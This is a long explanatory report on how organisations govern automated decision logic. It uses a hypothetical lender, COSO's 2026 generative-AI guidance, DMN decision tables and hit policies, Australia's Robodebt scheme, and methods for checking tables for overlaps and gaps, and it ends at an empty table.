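# Governing automated decision logic: how management explains and supervises decisions made with machines

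## Business processes, decision logic and decision architectures

Many organisations now let software decide, or help to decide, matters that staff once settled alone, such as whether a bank lends, whether an insurer pays a claim, which job applicants get an interview, and who receives a public benefit. Decision logic is whatever turns the facts of such a case into an outcome. It can be a list of written rules, a statistical model, a cut-off, the instructions to a language model, a loan officer's judgement, or several of these in a chain. Managers govern this logic when they know what it is, monitor it, and can change it or switch it off. For this they draw on internal control, an older discipline that accountants and auditors built mainly to check that people follow procedures.

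### The process and its controls

A business process is the ordered set of steps by which staff and systems carry a piece of work from start to finish. In consumer lending, the steps might be to receive the application, confirm the applicant's identity, fetch a credit report, decide whether to lend, write to the applicant and pay out the money. Analysts usually draw a process as a flow chart, often using a standard called Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), which has a box for each task and shows who or what performs it.

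Internal control is the set of policies and checks by which an organisation gains reasonable assurance that its operations, reporting and compliance are sound. The definition goes back to COSO, a private-sector body funded by five American accounting and auditing associations. COSO's 2013 wording, reproduced in PwC's *Fine tuning your internal controls with COSO*, describes internal control as a process that the board, management and other staff carry out. The assurance is only "reasonable" because no affordable set of checks rules out every error. US federal agencies follow a similar framework, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Under the 2025 revision, which took effect with fiscal year 2026, managers should give priority to controls that prevent errors.

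The checks are called control activities. COSO's examples include approvals, verifications, reconciliations and reviews of business performance, some manual and some automated. For a lending process, authorisation, separation of duties and evidence matter most.

Authorisation means that someone with the right authority approved the step. For example, a branch manager may approve loans up to a set amount, and a regional manager anything larger. Separation of duties means that no one person controls a transaction from end to end, so the officer who approves a loan does not also release the money. The Open University's course *Corporate fraud and criminal behaviour* teaches this control, which helps prevent fraud because a person who controls every step can both steal and hide the theft. Where a firm is too small to split the work, COSO expects management to choose an alternative control. Evidence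 is whatever proves that somebody did the step, such as a time-stamped log entry, a signed form or a copy of the letter. An auditor checks for it in a sample of loan files.

Such checks take little effort for what they catch. A missing approval is a real failure, and an auditor can find it without judging whether the loan was a good idea.

### The logic inside one box

A flow chart of a business process shows a decision as a single box. Silver points out in *What Is DMN?* that companies had long had a common way to diagram the sequence of their activities but nothing comparable for the logic of their decisions. The Object Management Group (OMG), a computer industry standards consortium, publishes Decision Model and Notation (DMN) to fill that gap. The DMN glossary defines a decision as the act of determining an output from a number of inputs, and decision logic as what fixes how the output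 follows from them. A reader can learn from the process who does what and when, but needs the decision logic to learn why a case gets one outcome rather than another.

In OMG's example of a loan application, two tasks on the process chart, "Decide bureau strategy" and "Decide routing", contain all the automated reasoning. A scorecard adds up points for the applicant's age, marital status and employment status, giving a total between 70 and 150. A table converts that total, together with whether she is already a customer, into a risk category. Eligibility rules combine the category with her age and a calculation of what she can afford. If she passes, the lender may buy data from a credit bureau. A second set of rules then uses her credit score and any bankruptcy to decline the application, refer it to a credit officer, or accept it without review.

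Some of the choices in such a model are easy to miss. An application can match more than one routing rule, for instance when an applicant has a good credit score but a past bankruptcy. The table resolves the conflict by a priority order among the outcomes, and setting that order is as much a decision about applicants as writing the rules. How to handle missing data is another such choice. OMG notes that for full automation, the logic must return a result for any possible set of inputs. In the loan example, some applications skip the credit bureau, so the routing rules must also cover applications with no credit score.

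Partial automation is more common than full automation, and when a decision is partly automated, the notation lets an analyst leave the human part blank. In the example, the credit officer's review has a question (should the lender accept this application?) and two allowed answers, but no logic. That is sensible for building software but inadequate for governing the decision, because the officer's review determines the outcomes for referred applicants. A broader definition of "decision logic", which includes the officer's judgement along with any prompts and thresholds, suits management better, even though nobody can write all of it down as a table.

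### Decision architecture

A decision architecture is the arrangement of data, rules, models, thresholds and review points that produces one kind of decision. The term has no standard definition, and OMG's glossary has no entry for it. Firms that sell advice and software in this field use it and related terms loosely, so firms that share a term may not share a method. Adfutura, a consultancy, treats decision architecture as something a client maps, starting from a small number of important decisions. SAS (2026), a software vendor, prefers the term "decision governance" for much the same subject, and includes optimisation logic and policy constraints among the components of a decision. IBM's *Why risk should determine your AI architecture* is mostly about which type of AI a buyer should procure.

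The idea is still useful because the parts of one decision often belong to different teams. For example, a data group builds the model, a credit department sets the cut-off, and a supplier provides the language model. Even if each does its part properly, the combined process can treat some applicants badly.

Choice architecture is different from decision architecture. Behavioural economists use the term for the way an organisation presents options to people, such as which pension plan is the default or which dish comes first on a menu. The order in which a lender's website lists its loans is part of its choice architecture, while its decision architecture covers what the lender does with an application after the customer submits it.

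### Kinds of decision logic

The logic itself comes in a handful of kinds:

- Fixed rules are if-then statements that people write, such as "decline anyone under 18".
- A statistical scorecard gives points for a few facts about the case, with weights that analysts derive from past cases, and adds them up.
- A machine-learned model is a formula that a training program fits to many past cases, often with more inputs and interactions than a person can follow.
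- A language model produces text in response to a prompt, so it can summarise documents and write a recommendation.
- An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps with tools.
- A mixture chains several of these together, with or without a person somewhere along the way.

Most enterprise deployments are mixtures, according to IBM. Agents are no longer unusual. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at the MIT business school, describes a New Zealand telecommunications company, One NZ, that had more than fifty agents in operation in early 2026.

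For internal control, the main distinction is between logic that follows fixed steps and logic that estimates or generates. Emett (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, guidance that COSO commissioned, contrasts older software robots, which execute predefined tasks, with generative AI, whose outputs can be wrong even when they sound certain. Controls should therefore treat those outputs as claims that need validation. IBM draws a similar line but groups most machine learning with language models, as systems in which the same input can produce a different output from one run to the next. That description fits language models, but a credit model that has been trained and then frozen will normally return the same number every time for the same application. People call it probabilistic because the number estimates a probability. An auditor can therefore re-run the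 credit model and expect a match, while a second run of the language model may give a different summary or even a different recommendation.

### A lender and one applicant

A hypothetical lender uses several kinds of decision logic. Fixed rules check whether an applicant is eligible and flag possible fraud. A machine-learned model then estimates the probability that she will default on the loan. The lender approves the loan if the probability is below 5%, refers the application to a loan officer if it is from 5% to 12%, and declines it if it is above 12%. For referred applications only, a language model summarises the applicant's bank statements and recommends an outcome, and the officer decides.

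One applicant passes the eligibility rules, scores 14%, and receives a letter declining her loan. No loan officer saw her application, and neither a person nor a machine read her bank statements, because those checks happen only for scores within a certain band and hers was past it.

An auditor who checks her file against the procedure can establish a good deal, as the table sets out.

| Part of the decision | What a procedural check can confirm | What it leaves open |
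|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and fraud rules | The rules ran and she passed | Whether these are the right rules |
| Default model | The approved version ran on her application and returned 14% | Why 14% and not, say, 11% |
| Cut-off | The system applied the 12% limit in force that day | Why 12%, and who chose it |
| Letter | The lender sent it on time | Whether its reasons match what drove the score |

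The 14% describes a group. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its estimates match what later happens, about 14 of every 100 applicants with her score will default and 86 will repay. The lender has therefore found that she belongs to a group it does not want to lend to, not that she herself would default. Why the model put her in that group depends on her data and how the model works, and it is hard to say what would count as an explanation.

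The 12% cut-off does not have to come from a model. The lender could have calculated it from the average profit and loss on a loan. If a loan earns 600 when the borrower repays and loses 4,400 when she defaults, the expected profit at a default probability of *p* is 600 × (1 − *p*) − 4,400 × *p*, which is zero when *p* = 600 / 5,000, or 12%. If the true average loss is 3,000, the break-even point rises to 600 / 3,600, or about 16.7%, and an applicant at 14% is worth lending to, even though her data and score are the same. The decision therefore depends on an assumption about losses in a calculation she will never see. An auditor with only her file cannot tell whether anybody did the calculation or whether someone picked 12% because it was last year's figure.

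Good internal control can narrow this gap. Emett recommends that organisations treat prompts and thresholds as controlled settings, with documented approval for every change. In his example, software posts accounting entries automatically when it is confident enough of a match. Any change to the confidence threshold needs several approvers, logged evidence, and a sample of results afterwards to confirm accuracy. A lender that worked this way would know who approved the 12% figure, but might still have no good explanation for it.

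Lowenstein Sandler's *Project Zero for AI Governance* says that many organisations are worse placed than that, and that even those with tools for discovering AI and mapping their data often cannot establish which system made a decision, with what data and under whose authority. The law firm sells advice on this problem, so its claim about how often it occurs deserves some caution, but the declined applicant's lawyer would ask about all three.

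To answer them, management needs an account of the logic that explains both the 14% and the 12%. It also needs a way to supervise that logic across all applicants, so that it notices when the model or the cut-off has gone wrong and can change or stop it. Finally, someone must answer for the outcome, but this need not be the person who handles the case. In OMG's loan example, credit officers decide referred applications, while the credit risk department owns the definition of how they should decide. According to MIT CISR, One NZ deploys no agent without a named business owner, and the chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles its accounts.

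## Why following the procedure does not settle the matter

The declined applicant's file can pass every procedural check even if nobody at the lender knows whether 12% was a sensible cut-off. Several writers on governance conclude that management must examine the decision logic as well as the steps around it. Their argument has three parts:

1. Organisations now settle in advance, in data, models and thresholds, much of the judgement that staff once exercised case by case.
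2. Staff and systems can follow every step while the logic is wrong, or while a system does a different job from the one management approved.
3. The people who answer for a decision must therefore be able to examine its logic as well as its steps.

The argument is mostly right, though less new than some of its advocates suggest.

### Judgement settled in advance

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US rules on companies' financial controls. Mugambi, a finance manager who once worked at PwC and Deloitte, writes in *Compliance Week* that controls since then have assumed that an identifiable person makes each important decision. An auditor can ask that person for reasons, and management can hold them to account. When a company adopts AI, much of the judgement goes into training data, model logic, thresholds and the handling of exceptions, often long before compliance or audit staff see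 the system. Testing the controls then confirms that the system ran as intended, but explaining why it produced a particular result becomes harder.

The hypothetical lender fits this description. A loan officer working without a model might have met an applicant with irregular earnings, asked about them, and lent her the money. At this lender, whoever set the cut-off at 12% decided her case, perhaps a year before she applied and without knowing anything about her.

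Policy manuals have always contained thresholds written by people who never met the applicants, such as a rule that officers must decline anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. Automating such rules is therefore a change of degree. It still matters, because an officer applying a manual may notice that a rule does not fit the case and ask for an exception.

Officers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas software repeats the same one. Suppose the lender receives 50,000 applications a year, of which 2,500 score between 12% and 16.7%. If it overestimated its losses and the true break-even point is 16.7%, that one error makes it turn away 2,500 worthwhile loans a year. It may never find out, because it can't see whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

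Centralised logic does have an advantage once somebody finds the error, because a single change corrects it for every later applicant. A training course for loan officers could not guarantee the same result.

### Correct steps, different job

A system can also drift from the job that management approved. In *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 post on the Oxford Business Law Blog, Erpenbach distinguishes procedural continuity from operational continuity. A system has procedural continuity while its approval, documentation and risk register entry remain in place, and operational continuity while it keeps doing the same job in practice. Erpenbach argues that a system can lose operational continuity while keeping procedural continuity, for instance when a provider updates the model, someone connects a new data source, or staff come to rely on the output more than anyone planned.

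She gives several examples. Managers introduce a tool to support a decision, but the people around it defer to its output, so the tool in effect makes the decision. A firm adopts a model to summarise documents, and staff then use it to rank or screen them, which carries different legal risks. A provider's routine update changes how a system behaves, but nobody reviews the system again because the paperwork still refers to the original approval.

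Something similar could happen at the lender. Suppose applications referred to loan officers back up, and a team leader sorts the queue by the language model's recommendation, with the likely declines at the bottom. Applications lapse after 30 days, so some at the bottom lapse before an officer sees them. An auditor who samples the decided files will find an approved model and an officer's signature on every one. The sample will not include the lapsed applications, for which the language model's recommendation determined the outcome.

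Erpenbach gives no data and names no company, so her post shows that this can happen but not how often. She wants firms to keep their procedural controls, which she calls "the backbone of responsible AI use", and to add a periodic check that the system still does the job management approved. The check depends on those controls, because a lender without a list of its systems, a record of their approved uses or a log of changes would have nothing to compare current practice with.

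### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO published its guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. In the guidance, Emett, Eulerich and three co-authors classify systems by what they do rather than by product or supplier. They list risks and controls for each of eight capabilities.

| Capability | Example | One of the risks |
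|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Pulling details from customer emails | The system extracts the wrong field |
| Data transformation and integration | Applying one set of product categories across several platforms | A mapping error corrupts data unnoticed |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching invoices to purchase orders | Thresholds creep until too much goes through automatically |
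| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running reconciliations and assigning follow-up work | Routing breaks the separation of duties |
| Judgement, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting customer demand | Reviewers rely too heavily on the output |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Scanning sensor data for signs of equipment failure | Staff tire of alerts and miss a real incident |
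| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condensing new privacy rules for a compliance officer | The summary leaves out a source or uses an old one |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping a programmer write code | Users enter sensitive data in an unsecured tool |

This classification helps with the problem Erpenbach describes. When the lender's team leader uses summaries to sort applicants, the tool moves from summarisation towards judgement. Emett and Eulerich expect more controls for judgement: qualified reviewers for all material outputs, a record of any reviewer's dissent, and a comparison of forecasts with what later happened. A manager who knows the categories has a reason to ask whether the original controls are still enough.

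In one of their illustrative cases, a legal team uses generative AI to find "termination for convenience" clauses, which let a party end a contract without showing a breach. The tool is accurate on clean PDF files but much less accurate on scanned faxes. The team therefore adds a step that identifies the document type and sends low-confidence faxes to a person. Reviewers must also confirm each extraction before anyone bases a legal decision on it. Later, a supplier updates its text-recognition software and accuracy falls. Quarterly monitoring detects the drop, and the team restores the earlier version within 24 hours.

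This control compares the tool's output with the contracts, so it can catch an error that a signed approval form would not reveal. It also catches the kind of supplier update that worries Erpenbach, but a quarterly check could leave the team with bad extractions for nearly three months.

For controls over financial reporting, the guidance also distinguishes relying on AI from using it. If software matches accounting entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the postings from its output alone, management is relying on the AI. If someone repeats the match on all the items or a sample and documents the result, management is only using it. Relying on the AI requires stronger evidence, including a record of the prompt, the configuration and the model version. The same test would be useful outside accounting because it depends on what the reviewer does, not on whether the flow chart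 shows a reviewer.

EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* presents the guidance as a larger change than Emett and Eulerich do. EY says it "redefines internal control" and moves control "upstream", to the point where AI first shapes a judgement. Emett and Eulerich adapt the five components and 17 principles of COSO's 2013 framework and write that generative AI "doesn't change that foundation". EY also says that records of AI-assisted judgements must exist within the reporting period in which a company relies on them. The guidance's chapter on control activities calls for documentation in proportion to significance and regulatory exposure.

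Accounting firms have a commercial interest in the stronger reading. EY employs one of the guidance's co-authors, who says his views are his own. TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* notes that Deloitte staff wrote COSO's earlier paper on AI in 2021. Deloitte now promotes the new guidance alongside its own AI framework. EisnerAmper, another accounting firm, tells clients that external auditors will increasingly refer to the guidance and that aligning with it early will prepare them for audits. This interest doesn't make the reading wrong, but auditors can help make it true by predicting that other auditors will expect companies to follow the guidance.

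### Answering for a decision

Even if judgement has moved and systems drift, whether managers must examine the logic depends on what it means to answer for a decision. Erpenbach argues that it means more than showing that staff obeyed the policy, for which procedural evidence would be enough. In her view, a company stays responsible for a decision it delegates to a system, however carefully it documents the delegation, and a clean process is evidence of diligence but cannot replace it. Mugambi adds the practical worry that compliance and audit staff will have to answer for outcomes without the authority or access to question what produced them.

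People never fully explained their judgements either. A loan officer who declined an applicant in 1985 might have told her manager that something about the application felt wrong, and the manager might have accepted that. She may not have known what influenced her. Requiring a complete account of every automated decision would therefore hold software to a standard that staff never met.

Managers could supervise a loan officer even when they could not see her reasoning. They could question her, compare her loans with those of her colleagues, lower her lending limit, or give a difficult case to someone else. They need similar ways to supervise software. Somebody at the lender must be able to find out what the cut-off is and why, try a different one on past applications, and change it if the results are better. They can do this without following every calculation inside the default model.

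Not every director has to do the work in person. Emett and Eulerich say that oversight bodies should be able to challenge assumptions, request independent validation and order corrections. A board can do this through people it trusts, as long as they can see the logic and have the standing to object to it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test for the argument because its logic was simple and several people in authority looked at it. The government began the scheme in 2015 to recover social security benefits it believed it had overpaid. In 2019 it stopped raising debts based solely on the scheme's central method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, later investigated what had gone wrong. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview chapter of the commission's report in full.

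The scheme's central rule was income averaging, which divided a person's earnings for the year equally among its fortnights. Under this rule, if the average was too high for the benefit she had received in a fortnight, she owed money back. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services averaged the tax office's annual income figure, compared the average with what the recipient had declared for each fortnight, and invited her to show that she had not under-reported. If she failed to do so, the department demanded repayment.

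Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work and receives a benefit for the other 13, truthfully declaring no earnings. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100 a fortnight. The system averages her annual income of $13,000 to $500 a fortnight and calculates that she was overpaid (500 − 100) × 0.5 = $200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or $2,600 in all. The scheme's 10% penalty brings the demand to $2,860, but she owes nothing because she had no earnings while she was on benefit.

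Logging on might not have helped her. Some recipients confirmed the annual figure because it was correct. The system then averaged it and raised a debt, though it had not warned them that it would use their answer that way. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings through the year. Stable earnings were especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

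The debts were unlawful because Australia's Social Security Act bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, which an average cannot show. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over matching periods. A Federal Court declaration followed in the Amato case. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Instead it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

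The scheme moved judgement to an earlier stage, as Mugambi describes, although it used a fixed rule rather than AI. Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records only prompted an investigation. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the recipient's employers for details. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those most likely to show a large overpayment. LSJ reports that officers seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the system averaged automatically unless it had other evidence it accepted, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week.

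Trials in 2015 had already shown that only about 40% of people contacted the department after it wrote to them. The department was therefore likely to decide most cases by averaging, though officials later described it as a last resort. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Robodebt is a less clear example of correct steps with wrong logic. Its software also had faults, such as deleting income that people had declared and counting some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. Even without those faults, it would have raised unlawful debts because it was designed to average income.

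The approvals were not sound either. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission made both findings on the civil standard of proof and did not refer either official for prosecution.

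Defenders of procedural controls can argue, with good reason, that Robodebt happened because people subverted the procedure, and that an honest Cabinet process would have stopped it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every such proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and include any legal advice on the point. But these controls work because they require a qualified person to judge the rule itself. In March 2015, the proposal would have passed a check that Cabinet had received and approved it.

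Access to the logic was not enough either. The Ombudsman's staff examined the system's business rules in 2017, and he reported that the rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". But officials had misled his office about the 2014 advice, and he chose not to question in his report whether averaging had legal authority. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The people who answer for a decision need to have the relevant advice, examine the decision's logic against the right standard, and be willing to say when it fails.

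The department also did not learn from its individual mistakes. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside several debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging in others. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not easily find out that the same argument had already succeeded.

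Logic that anyone can explain may still be unjustified. With the student's data, an analyst could work out the $2,600 by hand and reach the same figure every time, but that would explain the debt without showing that she owed it. To justify the debt, the department would have had to show that the law allowed averaging and that her earnings were even across the year. The debt notices gave no explanation, although one might have led her to spot the false assumption and challenge it.

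The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider a legal framework for automation that would have agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use. That list omits lawfulness, but the recommendations on Cabinet proposals deal with it. The government promised to consider both ideas, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

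Guidance that concentrates on advanced AI can miss this kind of risk. Emett and Eulerich sensibly advise organisations to consider whether a simpler technology would be more reliable than generative AI, but a simple rule can consistently make the same mistake. Their guidance also excludes systems that follow predefined rules, which it does not count as AI. COSO's general framework still applies to such systems, and COSO has separate guidance on software robots. But a department that reviewed only its generative AI tools would have missed income averaging.

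## Mapping a decision and recording each case

To examine the logic of a decision, managers need a map showing who owns the decision, what goes into it and how the parts produce an outcome. The map alone can't show which rule applied to a particular declined applicant, so they also need a record of each case to reconstruct what happened. They can only understand an entry such as "rule 3, version 31" if they can look up that version of the rules.

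### An inventory of decisions

Many organisations list their AI by product, much as banks keep inventories of their models. The hypothetical lender's list would have separate lines for the rules engine, the default model and the language model, but no line would show that the three together determine who gets a loan.

Lowenstein Sandler advises clients to map where AI makes decisions rather than where it exists. In its example, a customer support department has an AI assistant that drafts replies, a model that ranks customers by priority, and a software robot that pays refunds through the billing system. Together these determine who gets a refund and how soon, though the company may not think of them as one system.

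The lender's entry for its loan decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to approve, refer or decline a personal loan application |
| Owner | Head of credit risk |
| Purpose | To lend where the expected profit is positive and the applicant can afford the repayments |
| People affected | About 50,000 applicants a year, and anyone who depends on their income |
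| Components | Eligibility and fraud rules, default model, 5% and 12% cut-offs, language model, loan officers, letter templates |
| Permitted use | The language model may summarise statements and recommend an outcome on referred applications. Nobody may use its recommendation to order the queue. |

The last line would have ruled out the team leader's sorting of referred applications by the language model's recommendation. A reviewer checking an inventory of decisions could notice that "which referred application an officer reads first" has no entry and no owner. A list of software would not have revealed the change he made, because the software stayed the same.

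Someone still has to look for new decisions, since a team leader who reorders a queue is unlikely to think of it as one. Lowenstein Sandler expects organisations to keep finding decisions they had missed, especially once they start monitoring their systems, and to revise the map each time. It suggests starting with three to five decisions that affect customers or employees, giving priority to those that fall in areas with strict anti-discrimination law, pose a safety risk, involve sensitive personal data or directly affect individuals. Consumer lending meets nearly all of these criteria. The firm bases its advice on what its lawyers saw at a 2026 security trade conference, which is weak evidence, but a lender risks little by trying it on one decision.

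### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

An inventory soon contains more decisions than managers can supervise closely. In June 2026, MIT CISR published a matrix that sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how bad the consequences of an error would be and how hard they would be to reverse). Each combination has a name and a recommended division of work.

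| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended approach | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, with a process owner who watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Automate within set limits, with staff for exceptions and a risk owner who can change the system | Letting an agent upgrade a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Let staff experiment with AI and choose among its outputs | Drafting ideas for a campaign |
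| Strategic | High | High | Have people decide, using AI for analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One NZ's leaders set a limit in advance for its customer service agents: the company must never get a customer's price wrong. They used that limit to choose which interactions to automate. A decision's classification can also go out of date. One NZ's marketing teams first had agents draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR treats this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions, with new questions about who is accountable.

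The matrix comes from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The interviews can show which distinctions executives find useful and how they say they divide the work, but not whether companies using the matrix make better decisions, because nobody compared them with companies that don't use it. The executives were also describing systems that they or their colleagues are responsible for. The briefing describes decisions at only one company, One NZ, and some of that material came from One NZ with its approval. The matrix is best used as a set of questions for the owner of each decision.

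Those questions are hard for the lender to answer about loan decisions as a whole. Applying the 12% cut-off to one application involves little ambiguity, because 14% is more than 12%, but choosing the cut-off depends on an uncertain estimate of losses. If the lender lists "loan decisions" as a single item, it may classify the whole as consequential and still treat the cut-off as a technical setting. It should therefore list the choice of cut-off as a separate decision with its own owner.

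Risk also needs a careful definition, because the financial, operational and reputational impacts that MIT CISR counts are mostly harms to the company. When the lender turns away an applicant who would have repaid, it loses 600 in profit, and she may lose the car she needs for work. Whoever fills in the inventory's line for people affected has to record her loss, even if the matrix leaves it out.

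### What the decision depends on

For its most important decisions, the lender needs more detail than an inventory gives. The Object Management Group's (OMG) *Decision Model and Notation* (2019), version 1.2 of the DMN standard, describes each decision at two levels, with a diagram of what it depends on and a precise statement of its logic. Version 1.5 became formal in August 2024, and a beta of version 1.6 followed in September, according to OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024).

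Besides the decisions themselves, the requirements diagram has three main kinds of element:

- Input data are facts from outside, such as the application form.
- A business knowledge model is a reusable piece of logic, such as a set of rules or a trained model.
- A knowledge source is an authority for the logic, such as a statute, a policy document or the manager who maintains the rules.

In the lender's diagram, "loan outcome" would be at the top. Arrows would run into it from two other decisions, "fraud flag" and "default estimate", which would need the application and the credit report. The default estimate would also have an arrow from the trained model, which DMN treats as a function that the decision calls. The credit policy would appear as the knowledge source for the cut-offs, with its owner's name attached.

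A manager can use such a diagram to trace the effect of a change. If the credit bureau changes its reports, she can follow the arrows from the report to every decision that depends on it. The standard also rules out circular logic. If the fraud rules used the default estimate while the default estimate used the fraud flag, neither decision could come first, and the diagram would be invalid.

The diagram is weaker on authority because OMG classes knowledge sources as documentation, outside the logic that the software runs. The lender's diagram could therefore name a credit policy that set the cut-off at 10% while the software applied 12%, and the software would still run normally.

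### The lender's decision table

The usual way to write the logic in DMN is a decision table. Each row is a rule, with columns for the conditions and a column for the outcome. A dash means the condition does not matter for that rule. A rule matches a case when all its conditions hold.

The lender might write its table like this:

| Rule | Default probability | Fraud flag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
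| 1 | Below 5% | – | Approve |
| 2 | 5% to 12% | – | Refer |
| 3 | Above 12% | – | Decline |
| 4 | – | Yes | Refer |

The declined applicant, with a score of 14% and no fraud flag, matches only rule 3. But an applicant with a score of 3% and a fraud flag matches both rule 1, which approves him, and rule 4, which refers him to a loan officer. Whoever wrote the table probably meant rule 4 to take priority, but the four rows don't specify that.

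DMN settles it with a hit policy, a one-letter code in the corner of the table that fixes what happens when several rules match. Four policies return a single result:

- Unique, the default, forbids overlapping rules altogether.
- Any allows rules to overlap if they give the same outcome.
- Priority picks the outcome that comes highest in a ranked list.
- First picks the first matching rule from the top.

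The other three policies (output order, rule order and collect) can return every match. A lender could use one of them to gather all the reasons for referring an application, whereas a single-result policy would return only one outcome.

The choice of policy changes who gets a loan:

| Hit policy | Score 3%, flagged | Score 14%, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Table not allowed | Table not allowed |
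| Any | Undefined | Undefined |
| Priority: decline, refer, approve | Refer | Decline |
| Priority: refer, decline, approve | Refer | Refer |
| First, in the order written | Approve | Decline |

Under the First policy, the lender pays out money to an applicant flagged for suspected fraud, because rule 1 comes before rule 4. OMG advises against this policy because the meaning of the table depends on the order of its rows, which makes it hard to check by eye. Under the second priority order, the declined applicant has a clean application and gets a letter, but with the same score and a fraud flag she would have reached a loan officer.

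The lender can also remove the overlap by limiting rule 1 to applicants without a fraud flag and rule 4 to flagged applicants scoring below 5%. Every score would then match exactly one rule, the outcomes would be the same as under the first priority order, and the table would satisfy the Unique policy. This version is easier to audit because a reader can understand each row without checking the others.

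A missing score causes a different problem. Suppose the credit bureau's service is down and the model returns nothing for an applicant with no fraud flag. No rule in the original table matches the application. The outcome depends on the software around the table, which might stop the application or read the blank as zero and approve the loan under rule 1. Silver notes in *DMN hit policy* that the standard does not require a table to be complete, although completeness is normally best practice. The lender should add a fifth rule that refers any application without a score.

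### Checking a table, and why the model is different

A person can find these faults in a table of four rules, but not reliably in a table of a thousand. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) describes how software can find them. The method treats each rule as a rectangle with one dimension for each input column. Rules overlap where their rectangles share an area, and a rule is missing where no rectangle covers the space.

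A map of the lender's table has the score on the horizontal axis, from 0% to 100%, and the fraud flag on the vertical axis, with one band for "no" and one for "yes". Rules 1, 2 and 3 sit side by side and fill both bands. Rule 4 covers the full width of the "yes" band, so it overlaps with each of the other three. The overlap with rule 2 is harmless, because both rules refer the application.

The software sorts the points at which rules begin and end in the first column, then moves along them, keeping a list of the rules that apply at each point. This way it does not compare every possible applicant. Whenever a listed rule ends, the software checks which of the listed rules also share values in the next column. It searches for gaps in much the same way, but looks for stretches that no rule covers.

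To test the method, Calvanese and colleagues used 235,629 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued in 2013 and 2014. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade, then turned every path through a tree into a rule. This gave them nine tables of about 500, 1,000 or 1,500 rules. They introduced errors by widening or narrowing one cell in 10% of the rules. On an ordinary laptop processor, finding overlaps took 0.2 to 31 seconds and finding gaps took 0.2 to 18 seconds.

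They also compared their method with one they wrote to imitate a commercial editor. For a table with three columns and 1,492 rules, their method reported 812 sets of overlapping rules, while the imitation reported 23,115, many of them duplicates. An analyst is unlikely to read a list that long, but might work through 812. The test measured speed and length of output on artificial errors, so it does not show how many errors real lenders' tables contain. Commercial tools, including one from the software vendor Sparx Systems, offer similar checks.

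A completeness check covers only the input values the analyst has declared. OMG counts a table as complete if its rules cover every combination of expected input values. If the lender declares that scores run from 0% to 100%, a checker won't flag the lack of a rule for missing scores, because a missing score isn't an expected value. The analyst has to list "missing" as a possible input for the checker to detect that gap.

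The check also doesn't test whether the rules are right. Robodebt's income averaging would have passed, because it gave exactly one answer for every annual income. The lender's table would also pass with a cut-off of 12%, 16.7% or 2%.

For the same reason, checking for overlaps and gaps is no use on the default model. A trained model gives one number for every valid application, so it has no overlaps or gaps to find. Before Calvanese and colleagues introduced errors, all nine LendingClub tables were free of overlaps and gaps because they came from decision trees, and this would have been true however badly the trees predicted credit grades. A person can read the rules from a small tree, but a larger model may combine hundreds of trees or thousands of weights, with no single row that accounts for the 14%. The risk with a model is that its estimates don't match what borrowers go on to do, and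 the lender can only find that out by comparing the estimates with repayments.

### The record of one case

The map shows how the lender means to decide. To establish what happened to the declined applicant, someone needs a record that the system made at the time. It would have to include at least the following:

| Field | Her record |
|---|---|
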